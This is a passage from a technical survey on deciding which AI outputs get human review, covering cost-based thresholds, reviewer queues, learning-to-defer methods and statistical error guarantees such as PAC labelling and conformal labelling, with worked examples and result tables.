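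The band of scores to check becomes lopsided when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. If a wrong "no" costs 200 euros and a wrong "yes" costs 50, reviewers should check scores from 0.01 to 0.96. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that a two-threshold policy remains optimal with unequal error costs, provided the scores are calibrated. Under this policy, each output is accepted, rejected or checked, depending on which has the lowest expected cost at its score.

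Muric and Minton start from a fixed number of checks instead of a price. With a lower threshold τₗ and an upper threshold τᵤ, their formulas are:

- Review load = the number of outputs with τₗ ≤ p < τᵤ
- Expected false positives = Σ (1 − p) over outputs with p ≥ τᵤ
- Expected false negatives = Σ p over outputs with p < τₗ

Automatically answering yes to ten outputs that each score 0.95 adds 0.5 expected false positives. An automatic decision at score p is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so a check by a perfect reviewer removes 0.5 expected errors at a score of 0.5 but only 0.1 at a score of 0.9. With a fixed review budget, accuracy is highest when reviewers check the outputs that score closest to 0.5.

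Muric and Minton's stated objective does not quite match this result. It counts only true positives, so a team could maximise it by answering yes to everything and checking nothing. Counting all correct decisions, an alternative they mention in a footnote, avoids this problem.

The band moves when the goal is the F1 score, a common measure for finding rare items:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Correct "no" answers earn nothing. Answering yes to one more output adds 2p to the top of the fraction, on average, and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 whenever p is greater than F1/2. At an F1 of 0.6, the machine should answer yes to anything above 0.3, and checks are most valuable around that score. For accuracy, the checks worth at least half as much as the best one lie between 0.25 and 0.75. For an F1 of 0.6,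 the same calculation gives a band from 0.15 to 0.65.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 outputs with scores bunched near 0 and 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. With 20% of outputs under review, the best F1 was about 0.93. Their score distribution implies an F1 of about 0.88 with no review. It also implies that checking the first 20% of outputs removes about 40% of the errors and checking the next 20% removes another 25%, because later checks go to outputs that are more likely to be right.

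They also compared mixes with more high scores or more low scores, and found that the mix with more low scores needed much more review to reach the same F1. This happens because errors lower F1 more when there are fewer positives. They attributed it to less confident predictions, but the two halves of their mixtures are mirror images, so all three mixes contain equally uncertain outputs, and the same amount of checking would give the same accuracy.

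All these results assume perfect calibration and perfect reviewers. If reviewers catch the same share of errors at every score, the gains shrink but the order of the queue stays the same. If they struggle with ambiguous cases, the order can change too. For example, a reviewer who catches half the errors at a score of 0.5 and 90% at 0.7 prevents 0.25 errors per check at 0.5 but 0.27 at 0.7.

Calibration matters just as much. Muric and Minton applied the method to their own system for matching records and reported an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers to compare with, so they calculated the F1 from the system's own scores, and overconfident scores would have inflated it. According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates, which is one reason to set thresholds from labelled samples.

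### Why the cheapest plan checks all or none of a tier

The same rule also determines how much of a tier to check. If tier i has nᵢ outputs, an error rate eᵢ and a verification rate vᵢ, its expected cost is

nᵢ × [eᵢ × L + vᵢ × (k − eᵢ × c × L)]

The verification rate vᵢ appears only once in the total cost, multiplied by a constant, so the cost is linear in vᵢ. If a check costs less than it saves, every extra check in the tier lowers the total, and the best rate is 100%. If it costs more, the best rate is zero. An intermediate rate such as 50% can be optimal only if a check costs exactly what it saves, in which case every rate gives the same total.

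In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, the low-, medium- and high-risk tiers had error rates of 1%, 8% and 30%. At a 70% catch rate, a check prevents an average loss of 0.35 euros in the low-risk tier, 2.80 euros in the medium-risk tier and 10.50 euros in the high-risk tier. If each check costs 2 euros, it is worth reviewing every output in the medium- and high-risk tiers and none in the low-risk tier.

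| Verification rates (low / medium / high) | Checks | Errors left | Cost of checks (euros) | Cost of errors (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 | 600 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 100 / 100 / 100% | 10,000 | 180 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 29,000 |
| 5 / 50 / 100% | 2,800 | 304 | 5,600 | 15,200 | 20,800 |
| 0 / 60 / 100% | 2,800 | 289 | 5,600 | 14,500 | 20,100 |
| 0 / 100 / 100% | 4,000 | 222 | 8,000 | 11,100 | 19,100 |

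Limited capacity creates one exception. If the team can make only 2,800 checks, it should fill the high-risk tier first and spend the other 1,800 on the medium-risk tier, enough to check 60% of it. The medium-risk tier is then the marginal tier, the one where the budget runs out. One more check there would save 0.80 euros after subtracting its 2-euro cost, so 0.80 euros is the "shadow price" of capacity. Adding it to the cost of a check raises the threshold from 5.7% to 8%, which is the marginal tier's error rate.

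Minimising cost doesn't guarantee that a plan will meet an error limit. The cheapest plan in the table leaves 2.2% of outputs wrong, compared with 1.8% under full review, so it would fail a fixed limit of 2%. Meeting that limit would take about 3,140 extra checks in the low-risk tier, at 286 euros for each error removed. An organisation that insists on the limit in effect values an error at 286 euros or more, not 50.

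After one review, 9% of the high-risk outputs are still wrong. If a second reviewer also caught 70% of these, each second check would save 3.15 euros, more than a first check in the medium-risk tier. The second reviewer would probably catch fewer, because the remaining errors tend to be harder to catch.

Manufacturers have known the all-or-none result for decades. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a criterion for whether a factory should inspect all of its incoming parts or none, based on the defect rate and the costs. The criterion assumes that control charts monitor the process continuously and that no batch was made while the process was out of control. Papadakis, a quality engineer, analysed industrial cases in which full inspection had saved money. Deming aimed to improve the process until inspection could stop, but in several of these cases the factory had to keep inspecting everything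 indefinitely.

### What can justify partial checking

The all-or-none result depends on every check in a tier having the same cost and catch rate, and no value beyond the errors it finds. If those conditions hold, a middle rate, such as the 60% in the 15/60/95% scheme for qualitative coding, costs more than necessary.

**Estimating errors.** Checking 5% of the low-risk tier costs 600 euros and prevents about 105 euros of losses, so the other 495 euros are spent on estimating the tier's error rate. If that rate were 10% instead of 1%, checking the whole tier would save about 9,000 euros net. This audit is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an error rate that high is more than about 5%.

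Systems that adjust their own thresholds need such checks too. The algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues moves its thresholds only when a high-effort check reveals whether an output was right. It checks every output between the thresholds and a small random share of the others. Otherwise it would never detect any of the outputs it wrongly accepts.

**A cheaper check.** Suppose a quick look costs 0.50 euros and catches 40% of errors, while a full check costs 2 euros and catches 80%. The quick look is worth doing once the error probability reaches 2.5%. The full check costs 1.50 euros more and catches another 40% of errors, so it beats the quick look only when the error probability is above 7.5%. Outputs between 2.5% and 7.5% form a middle tier that gets only the quick look. The filter that Nie and colleagues built for candidate proofs is another cheap first check.

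Shorter checks make sense because reviewers usually find the most errors in the first minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that early checking catches the obvious errors and that deeper checking requires steps that take more effort, such as redoing a calculation or consulting an expert. In a common model of search, the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time, so if a full check catches 86% of errors, a check of half the length catches 63%. With the same total time, a team could give half of a tier the full check and catch 43% of the tier's errors, or give the whole tier the half-length check and catch 63%.

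Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this model to work out how long a check should last. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix during review and 600 minutes to deal with later. The threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, and above it the best checking time in minutes is

5 × ln(e / 0.85%)

This gives about 12 minutes of checking for a draft with a 10% chance of error and less than one minute at 1%. Errors escape in 0.85% of drafts until the AI's own error rate falls below that level. In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, because reviewers check less. The exact formula depends on the exponential assumption, and when Lijo tried other search patterns, the escape rate changed with the AI's error rate.

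Reviewers also need to know the error rate. If they underestimate it tenfold in the same example, they initially save about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. If they overestimate it tenfold, they lose only 7 minutes.

Lijo tested this on one AI reviewer. The reviewer checked AI-drafted briefs against company filings, and its prompt stated the costs. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching between the two near the break-even point. When the prompt understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none. The experiment provides no direct evidence about people.

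**Deterrence.** A fixed threshold is easy to exploit if someone benefits from getting bad outputs through. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) points out that in fraud detection or content moderation, attackers who learn which cases get little scrutiny can aim just below the cut-off. It suggests making some checks random while still checking risky cases more often. Deterrence matters much less when the errors are accidental.

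If reviewers tire and catch a smaller share of errors as their workload grows, each extra check is worth less than the last. Suppose they catch 80% of the errors they see when they check half of the medium-risk tier, but only 60% when they check all of it. Checking half costs 3,000 euros and catches 96 errors, worth 4,800 euros. Checking the other half costs another 3,000 euros but raises the total by only 48 errors, worth 2,400 euros. It is then best to check only part of the tier, and how much depends on how quickly reviewers tire.

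### Limited capacity and queues

A fixed price per check suits an organisation that can hire reviewers by the task. With a fixed team, each new check also delays everything behind it in the queue. In Wang and Rachev's model (*Operating Imperfect AI*, 2026), an output should go to a person only if the expected cost of automating it is at least the review fee plus the shadow price of a place in the queue, which accounts for that delay. The shadow price rises with the backlog, so the threshold should rise too.

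The paper's simulation shows why the basic rule can fail. Ten tasks arrive each minute, and five reviewers can handle 1.2 each, or 6 in total. With the paper's costs, a rule that ignored delay would send them about 6.6 tasks a minute in normal times and 8.0 when the AI was performing badly, so the queue would keep growing.

| Policy | Average cost | Average queue | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
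| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Threshold that follows the backlog | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Threshold that follows the backlog and the AI's reliability | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The comparison with the fixed threshold probably overstates the benefit of adaptive policies. The fixed policy's queue averaged 0.22 tasks, so it hardly used its five reviewers. A fixed cut-off at a risk score of 0.3 would have sent them about 4.2 tasks a minute, well within their capacity. The paper gives that capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, which does not match its other figures. The comparison between the two adaptive policies is more informative. Tracking the AI's reliability cut costs by only 4% but nearly halved severe errors.

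Bartolucci and Vivo also find that congestion raises the threshold. In their example, when risky drafts become more common, reviewers have more to do, and the best threshold rises from an error probability of 10.6% to 32.9%. They would then skip drafts with a 30% chance of being wrong. Wang and Rachev find that the threshold should fall when the AI becomes less reliable, but the two results are compatible. When the AI becomes less reliable in Wang and Rachev's model, the same score means a greater expected loss, and they assume that this outweighs the extra delay. In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, more drafts have high scores, but each score means what it did before.

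Skipping checks doesn't always shorten the queue, because missed errors may return as rework. Bartolucci and Vivo compare manual tasks that take an hour with AI drafts that take half an hour to review. Errors escape in 15% of the drafts and then take more than two hours to fix on average. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes of human time per task instead of 60. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives an average wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because a few very long jobs hold up the rest. AI shortens the wait only when the manual team is busy more than about 76% of the time.

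Sometimes no threshold will work. Wang and Rachev prove that if the checks needed to meet a safety limit exceed what the team can make, either the queue grows without end or the system breaks the limit. In the 10,000-output example, meeting the 2% limit takes about 7,140 checks. A team that can make only 2,800 needs more or better reviewers, a better model, or fewer outputs.

### Matching outputs to reviewers

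This section has so far treated reviewers as interchangeable. *Learning to defer* instead trains a system to decide who should handle each case. According to the survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024), the aim is to minimise the machine's loss on the cases it keeps plus the human's loss on the cases it hands over. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being right about each of two posts, one satirical and one full of technical terms, while a moderator has a 90% chance on the satirical post and a 60% chance on the technical one. A confidence threshold treats the posts alike, but learning to defer sends only the satirical one to the moderator.

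Early learning-to-defer methods assumed one human with unlimited time. In a team, a method that ignored workload limits would send every case to one expert if that person were best at everything. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, developed a method for fraud detection that avoids this. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a given case correctly. An optimiser then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. The method needs only one analyst's past decision per case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's decision on every case.

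In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. Alves and colleagues also warn against training the AI only on the cases it is expected to decide itself. The AI would then be weakest on the cases meant for people, which is dangerous if those people are away and it has to decide.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy rises briefly during warm-up and then falls as cases accumulate. Their system tracks how many cases the person has handled, so it may give a hard case to a fresh reviewer but leave a similar one to the AI later. It beat four earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image datasets. But the reviewers were simulated, with the kind of fatigue the system was designed for, and they did not recover during a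 session. The results show that tracking fatigue could help, but they don't measure how much it would help with real people.

Teams that deploy these systems also have to learn about their reviewers and the AI from incomplete data. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) notes that moderators see only the posts an algorithm selects for them, and that their verdicts reach the algorithm late when the queue is long. Sending more posts to review therefore produces more training data but delays it. Finding out which reviewer is best also costs money, because someone has to establish the right answers. Bui and Mai (2026) prove in *Who Should Verify?* that this can be expensive even when a single well-chosen answer would identify the best reviewer. In the worst case, a team with 100 unresolved items should expect to buy about 50 answers before finding that one.

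## Statistical theory: thresholds with a guaranteed error limit

Cost theory sets a threshold from the probability that each output is wrong, but a team with poorly calibrated scores doesn't know that probability. The team can instead have experts label a random sample of outputs, and use the labels to estimate how many errors each possible cut-off would let through. The scores then only have to put the outputs in a useful order. Since a sample may contain too few errors by chance, several recent methods add a safety margin, so that the error stays below a chosen limit with a stated probability, such as 95%.

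### Setting a threshold from a random sample

*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method called PAC labelling. The team using it chooses ε, the largest acceptable share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, and α, the risk of exceeding that share. "Approximately" means that a small share of the labels may be wrong, and "probably" means that this share may occasionally exceed ε. In the main tests, ε and α were both 5%.

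The AI first labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score. The team then takes four steps:

1. Draw m items at random from the whole dataset and have experts label them.
2. For each possible cut-off, count the sampled items that the AI got wrong and that score at or below the cut-off. Divide by m and add a safety margin, which gives an upper bound on the error.
3. Start at the lowest uncertainty and move up until the bound first exceeds ε. That point is the threshold.
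4. Have experts label everything at or above the threshold and keep the AI's labels below it. Expert labels from the sample also replace the AI's.

The bound in step 2 is on the share of all items that are both wrong and auto-accepted, which Traub and colleagues call generalized risk. If experts label every sampled item and α is 5%, a simple version of the bound is

e + 1.645 × √(e(1 − e) / m)

where e is the share of the sample that is wrong and falls at or below the cut-off. The margin shrinks as the sample grows, so a larger sample allows a more generous threshold. With a limit of 5%, the formula gives these results:

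| Sample size | Most errors allowed in the sample | As a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
| 2,000 | 85 | 4.3% |

A team with 10,000 items would therefore gain a lot by sampling 500 instead of 100, but much less by increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000. Experts would have reviewed the sampled items above the threshold anyway, so only those below it add work.

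The simple formula is an approximation that can fail in small samples. Candès and colleagues used it to decide which protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold needed an experiment. They set a limit of 0.36 on the average squared error, but the 95th percentile across runs was 0.367, slightly too high. For their tests with categories, they used a stricter bound that is valid at any sample size.

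The guarantee requires no assumptions about the AI or its uncertainty scores, because the only randomness is in the team's own sampling. If the scores are useless, the method stays within the limit by sending nearly everything to experts.

### Why testing every cut-off needs no correction

A dataset of 10,000 items may have thousands of possible cut-offs. If each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, some probably will be, and statisticians would normally widen all the margins to compensate. PAC labelling doesn't need wider margins, because raising the cut-off can only add errors to the auto-accepted part.

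Suppose the true error is 4.9% at a cut-off of 0.30 and 5.1% at the next one, 0.31. Every cut-off up to 0.30 is safe, so a bound that is too low there does no harm. The procedure can choose an unsafe cut-off only if it accepts 0.31, which requires the bound at 0.31 to be too low. The chance of that is at most 5%, however many other cut-offs there are.

### Guaranteed and fixed thresholds compared

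Candès and colleagues tested the method on three text-labelling tasks: the political bias of news articles, the stance of headlines on global warming, and whether a text contains misinformation. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the labels, and its stated confidence was the quality signal. The researchers compared the guaranteed threshold with two fixed cut-offs, one sending items to experts at 10% uncertainty or more and the other at 5% or more. Each cell in the last three columns gives the share of items that experts did not have to label, followed by the error in the finished dataset.

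| Task | Error with AI labels only | Guaranteed 5% limit | Fixed 10% cut-off | Fixed 5% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 37.7% | 13.8% spared, 4.1% error | 17.8% spared, 3.0% error | 8.4% spared, 1.1% error |
| Climate stance | 24.8% | 28.1% spared, 4.6% error | 62.5% spared, 10.1% error | 25.1% spared, 0.8% error |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% spared, 3.8% error | 50.4% spared, 7.1% error | 2.7% spared, 0.1% error |

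For the guaranteed threshold, the savings are averages over 1,000 runs, and the error is the level that 95% of runs stayed under. The fixed 10% cut-off saved experts far more work on climate stance and misinformation, but it exceeded the 5% error limit on both. It accepted only labels with a stated confidence above 90%, but 14% to 17% of those labels were wrong.

On media bias, however, the fixed 10% cut-off saved more work and left fewer errors. It also did slightly better on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, where it spared experts 60.3% of items with a 3.2% error, compared with 59.6% and 4.7%. Part of the difference is probably due to the random sample, which uses expert time on labels that the AI got right. But a team without that sample could not have known that the 10% cut-off was safe for media bias and unsafe for climate stance.

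A limit on errors across the whole dataset also allows a high error rate among the auto-accepted labels. In the less favourable media-bias runs, about 41 labels in every 1,000 were wrong, and all of these errors were among the roughly 138 labels that came from the AI on average. Someone who later uses only the AI-labelled articles would get much worse data than the 5% limit suggests.

Better confidence scores reduce the number of items that experts need to label. A model can be overconfident about one group of items and underconfident about another, in which case experts label items in the second group unnecessarily. Candès and colleagues therefore grouped the news sources by political leaning and adjusted GPT-4o's scores within each group. This raised the share of media-bias items that needed no expert label from 13.7% to 16.7%.

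Using a second model helped much more. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone spared experts 8.4% of the media-bias items, but a router that chose between Claude and GPT-4o for each article spared 41.6%. The router was trained to minimise the number of expert labels rather than to maximise accuracy, because even a model that is always right would leave every item to experts if it reported high uncertainty. The router also learned a new uncertainty score, so the gain doesn't come only from choosing the better model. Training the router requires a small set of items that experts have already labelled.

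These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably allow larger savings on the same tasks. But a recent application shows that the method can save nothing. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses it in a procedure that reviews test sessions until the estimated chance of failures nobody has seen yet is low enough. The limit in this comparison was 10%.

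| Method | Sessions evaluated | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Experts check every session | 3,045 | 3,045 |
| PAC labelling | 6,291 | 3,297 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8,943 | 896 |

PAC labelling let the AI handle nearly half the sessions, but the procedure had to reserve part of its error allowance for the AI's mistakes, so it needed twice as many sessions. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to correct a statistical estimate based on AI labels, without fixing the individual labels. It is the better choice when a team needs only the estimate.

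### Choosing between a fast model, a reasoning model and a person

PAC labelling has a single threshold, which separates AI labels from expert labels. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two. A fast model answers the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model answers those in the middle, and people answer the rest. The method uses a calibration sample to calculate an upper bound on the error for every pair of thresholds, then picks the cheapest pair whose bound is within the limit.

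The best-known result is for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The fast model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, got 91.8% right, and its reasoning version got 96.0%. With a 5% error limit, HyPAC cut the cost by 78.5% compared with having experts answer every problem. PAC labelling cut it by 70.9% with the fast model and 67.2% with the reasoning model.

The 78.5% saving is in tokens, not money or working hours. Zeng and colleagues counted each expert answer as 32,768 tokens, the most a model could generate for one problem. They calculated the saving on only 200 of the 500 problems. The other 300 formed the calibration set, and the method requested expert answers for about 90% of them. Over all 500 problems, the saving would be roughly a third. The calibration set would reduce the saving less in a large dataset, where its roughly 270 expert answers might be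 a small part of the total.

The reasoning model's error rate on MATH-500 was 4%, already below the limit, so a team that knew this would not have needed experts. The saving was smaller on harder benchmarks. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, HyPAC saved 49.4%, barely more than the 49.0% from the fast model and experts alone, because the reasoning model was hardly more accurate than the fast one (82% compared with 80%).

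A poor signal can make the process more expensive than using experts for everything. On Zebra-Logic, a set of logic puzzles, PAC labelling with the reasoning model's stated confidence increased the cost by 22%. The final error was 0.14%, which suggests that nearly every puzzle still went to an expert after the model had used its tokens.

The theory behind HyPAC is also less secure. It assumes that the reasoning model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, which is doubtful when their overall accuracy is nearly the same. With two thresholds, many pairs may be just over the error limit instead of a single critical point, so there are more chances to accept an unsafe pair because of a misleading bound. Zeng and colleagues argue that testing the pairs in a fixed order makes a correction unnecessary. But their order starts with the riskiest pairs, while the standard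 argument works only when testing starts with the safest and stops at the first failure.

The published results don't show whether this matters in practice. On MATH-500 the average error was 4.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across 100 random splits of the data. The error therefore probably exceeded 5% on some of the 200-problem test sets, though part of that variation is chance. Zeng and colleagues also report that with their default bound, the approximate one described above, the 95th percentile of the error sometimes exceeded the limit.

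### Limiting the error among accepted outputs only

Some users care only about the outputs they accept. For example, a team using a language model to rank chatbots by comparing pairs of their answers can discard the doubtful comparisons but wants the rest to be reliable. These users need a limit on selective risk, the error rate among auto-accepted outputs.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) set such a limit for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. They start with the strictest confidence threshold and calculate an upper bound on the error among the judgments it accepts, usually from about 500 human-labelled comparisons. They then loosen the threshold step by step and stop before the bound exceeds the limit. Selective risk can fall as well as rise as the threshold loosens, because a looser threshold may add a run of correct judgments. But the procedure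 must pass the first unsafe threshold before it can reach any other, so again it can choose an unsafe threshold only if the bound at that first one is too low.

The full system, cascaded selective evaluation, tries a cheap model first, passes doubtful cases to stronger models, and gives no verdict if no model's confidence score is high enough. To produce this score, each model imitates several human annotators after seeing examples of their choices, and the score is low when the imitations disagree. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge of chatbot answers, the score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the model's own probabilities.

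Researchers split the data at random 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted judgments reached the target agreement with people. The guarantee was meant to hold in at least 90% of the splits.

| Task and target | How they set the threshold | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement | Fixed at 90% confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| | Tuned on the sample, no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
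| | Tuned with a margin | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement | Fixed at 85% confidence | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| | Tuned on the sample, no margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| | Tuned with a margin | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The loosest threshold that meets the target on the sample meets it on new data only about half the time, because the sample is about as likely to understate the error rate as to overstate it. Adding a margin made the result much more reliable with little effect on coverage. The comparison isn't exact, because the version with a margin used three models and the others used only GPT-4-turbo.

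Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use a smaller margin and give a weaker guarantee. Their condition for a threshold simplifies to

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted judgments

where both counts come from the calibration sample and α is now the error limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and a threshold accepts 200 judgments in the sample. With no margin, up to 20 of them could be wrong. SCOPE allows 19, while the bound that Jung and colleagues use allows only 14. SCOPE's limit holds on average over many possible calibration samples, so a team that calibrates once may well end up above it.

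AI judges often prefer whichever answer comes first. To account for this bias, SCOPE has the judge compare each pair in both orders and bases its signal on the average of the two probabilities. If the judge gives an answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first but only 50% when it comes second, the average is 70%, and the comparison counts as fairly uncertain.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open models from 2024 as judges on three benchmarks, with a 10% error limit. SCOPE's average error was between 9.7% and 9.9% in all 12 combinations. A fixed confidence cut-off exceeded the limit in 11 of them, with errors of up to 25%. A threshold tuned without a margin exceeded it in all 12, usually by 0.3 percentage points or less. On one benchmark, lowering the limit from 10% to 5% reduced the coverage of Llama-3.1-70B from 54% to 7%.

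*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of average limit to a whole batch of labels. Its method, Conformal Labeling, compares new outputs with known mistakes. Suppose experts check 1,000 outputs and find 200 mistakes, and a certain cut-off would have accepted 20 of those mistakes, or 10%. A new batch of 10,000 should contain about 2,000 mistakes, and the same cut-off would accept about 200 of them. If it accepts 4,000 outputs altogether, the expected error rate among them is 5%. The method picks the cut-off that accepts the most outputs while meeting the limit, with small adjustments for sample size.

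Huang and colleagues tested the method on small and medium-sized open models newer than GPT-4o. With a 5% limit, it accepted 95% of the MATH-500 answers from the reasoning version of Qwen3, but only 5.2% of that model's answers were wrong before any were rejected. On a harder set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 6.0% wrong. Lowering the error among accepted answers to 4.7% meant rejecting 49% of all answers, and about 93% of the rejected answers were right. The uncertainty score barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and an error guarantee cannot correct that.

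The calibration sample doesn't have to be very large. On a set of medical questions, results varied much less between runs with 500 labels than with 100, and using 1,000 brought little further improvement.

### Where the guarantees stop

The methods give different guarantees, even when they use the same numerical limit. The last row covers CARED, a method for changing data, which is explained below.

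| Method | What the limit covers | How firmly it holds | If the data change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC labelling | Wrong labels in the whole dataset | In at least 95% of runs | Covers only the dataset sampled |
| HyPAC | Wrong labels among all future items | In about 95% of runs | No guarantee |
| Cascaded selective evaluation | Wrong judgments among those accepted | In at least 90% of runs | No guarantee |
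| SCOPE | Wrong judgments among those accepted | On average | No guarantee |
| Conformal Labeling | Wrong labels among those accepted | On average | No guarantee |
| CARED | Wrong AI labels among unaudited items | In the long run | Still holds |

All of these methods treat the expert's label as the truth, so their error limits don't cover expert mistakes. In the media-bias test, experts labelled about 86% of the articles. If 5% of those labels were wrong, they would add 4.3 percentage points to the overall error, on top of the 5% allowed for the AI. Expert mistakes in the calibration sample can also distort the threshold. If experts see the AI's labels and notice only 70% of the wrong ones, a true error of 7.1% will look like 5%. Experts should therefore label the sample without seeing the AI's answers.

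Human labels may also be least reliable on the items that these methods send to people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments on each of a set of chatbot comparisons. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority when the AI was confident enough to give a verdict, but only 82% did when it was not.

**Subgroups.** A dataset can meet its overall error limit even if the AI labels one group of texts badly. Suppose 500 of 10,000 texts are in Welsh, and the AI labels 40% of them wrongly but confidently. Those 200 errors are only 2% of the dataset, so a 5% limit could still hold. A team can set a separate threshold for each group, as in a version of Huang and colleagues' method, but each group then needs its own sample.

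To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a group's auto-accepted labels are wrong, reviewers must check at least 59 labels and find no errors. For 20 groups, that is 1,180 labels, and more if any errors turn up. Even then, each group has a 5% risk of exceeding its limit, so one of the 20 could be expected to do so. A scheme with a separate target for every category, such as CépiDc's, has the same problem.

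PAC labelling's guarantee holds for a one-off job because the sample comes from the dataset that needs labels, but it doesn't carry over to data collected later. HyPAC, SCOPE and the other methods that calibrate once and then handle new items depend on those items resembling the calibration sample.

Some tests suggest that moderate changes do little damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, and the target still held in more than 90% of runs. Zeng and colleagues calibrated HyPAC on normal photographs and tested it on increasingly distorted ones. The error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, below the 5% limit, but the cost saving fell from 41% to 21%. This is probably because the model became less confident as the images got worse, so more of them went to experts. The danger is greater when a model stays confident while its accuracy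 falls. Alves and Vermeersch's probe had this problem to some degree on new datasets.

Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, offer a guarantee that still holds under such changes but requires checking a random share of every batch. Their method, CARED, is for pathologists who label cells in tissue images. One pancreas slide contained more than 100,000 cells, and the mix of cell types varied so much between regions that a threshold set in one region could fail in the next.

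For each cell, CARED lists the types that are plausible according to the model, and it auto-accepts the label if the list has at most one type. Pathologists also check a random 10% of each batch, regardless of the scores. CARED becomes stricter when an audited cell's true type is missing from its list (a miss) and slightly more lenient when it is there. With a 10% error target, each miss has nine times the effect of a success, so the adjustments balance only when one audited cell in ten is a miss. CARED makes these adjustments separately for each cell type, which also addresses the subgroup problem.

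In tests on pancreas, lung and ovary tissue, the error stayed below the 10% target and up to 70% of cells went without expert review. The tests used labels derived from gene activity in place of pathologists' judgments. The target limits errors as a share of all unaudited cells, including those CARED leaves to pathologists, so the error rate among auto-accepted cells alone can be higher than 10%.

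The guarantee covers only the long run, so many errors may still get through just after a sudden change. Errors on rare cell types are especially likely to be missed. Endocrine cells made up 2% of the pancreas slide, so an audit of 50 cells from a batch of 500 would include only one on average. If the model started to mislabel them, CARED could take many batches to detect the change.

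## Simulated triage on past data

An organisation can test a triage scheme on past data before it changes anyone's work. It takes outputs whose right answers it already knows, uses the quality signal to sort them into tiers, and simulates reviewers checking a set share of each tier. It then corrects the errors those reviewers would have caught and counts the rest. This makes it easy to compare many policies on the same data. But since nobody actually reviews anything, the time per check and the catch rate are usually assumptions, and many simulations assume that reviewers catch every error.

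### How a 44.6% saving comes about

The scheme mentioned earlier, with verification rates of 15%, 60% and 95%, comes from Zhao and Liu's *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding*. They used 2,035 texts with known labels. Five models labelled each text once: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models had to predict the outcomes of 390 US Supreme Court cases from the oral arguments, recognise extreme political bias in 645 news articles, and name the medical specialty for 1,000 clinical reports.

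The scheme combines two signals. One is the entropy of the five models' answers, H, which measures how much they disagree. The other is confidence, c. Instead of asking for it directly, the prompt asked each model for "the risk that you will be punished if this prediction is wrong", on a scale from 0.50 to 0.99. Zhao and Liu subtracted this number from 1.5 and averaged the results. The quality score is

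Q = w₁ × (−H) + w₂ × c

where both signals are first put on a common scale. Zhao and Liu chose the weights w₁ and w₂ that gave the highest correlation between the score and accuracy.

| Texts | Correlation of disagreement with accuracy | Correlation of confidence with accuracy | Correlation of combined score with accuracy | Weights (w₁, w₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | −0.20 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 1.18, 0.74 |
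| Political | −0.27 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55, 1.29 |
| Medical | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.43, 0.39 |

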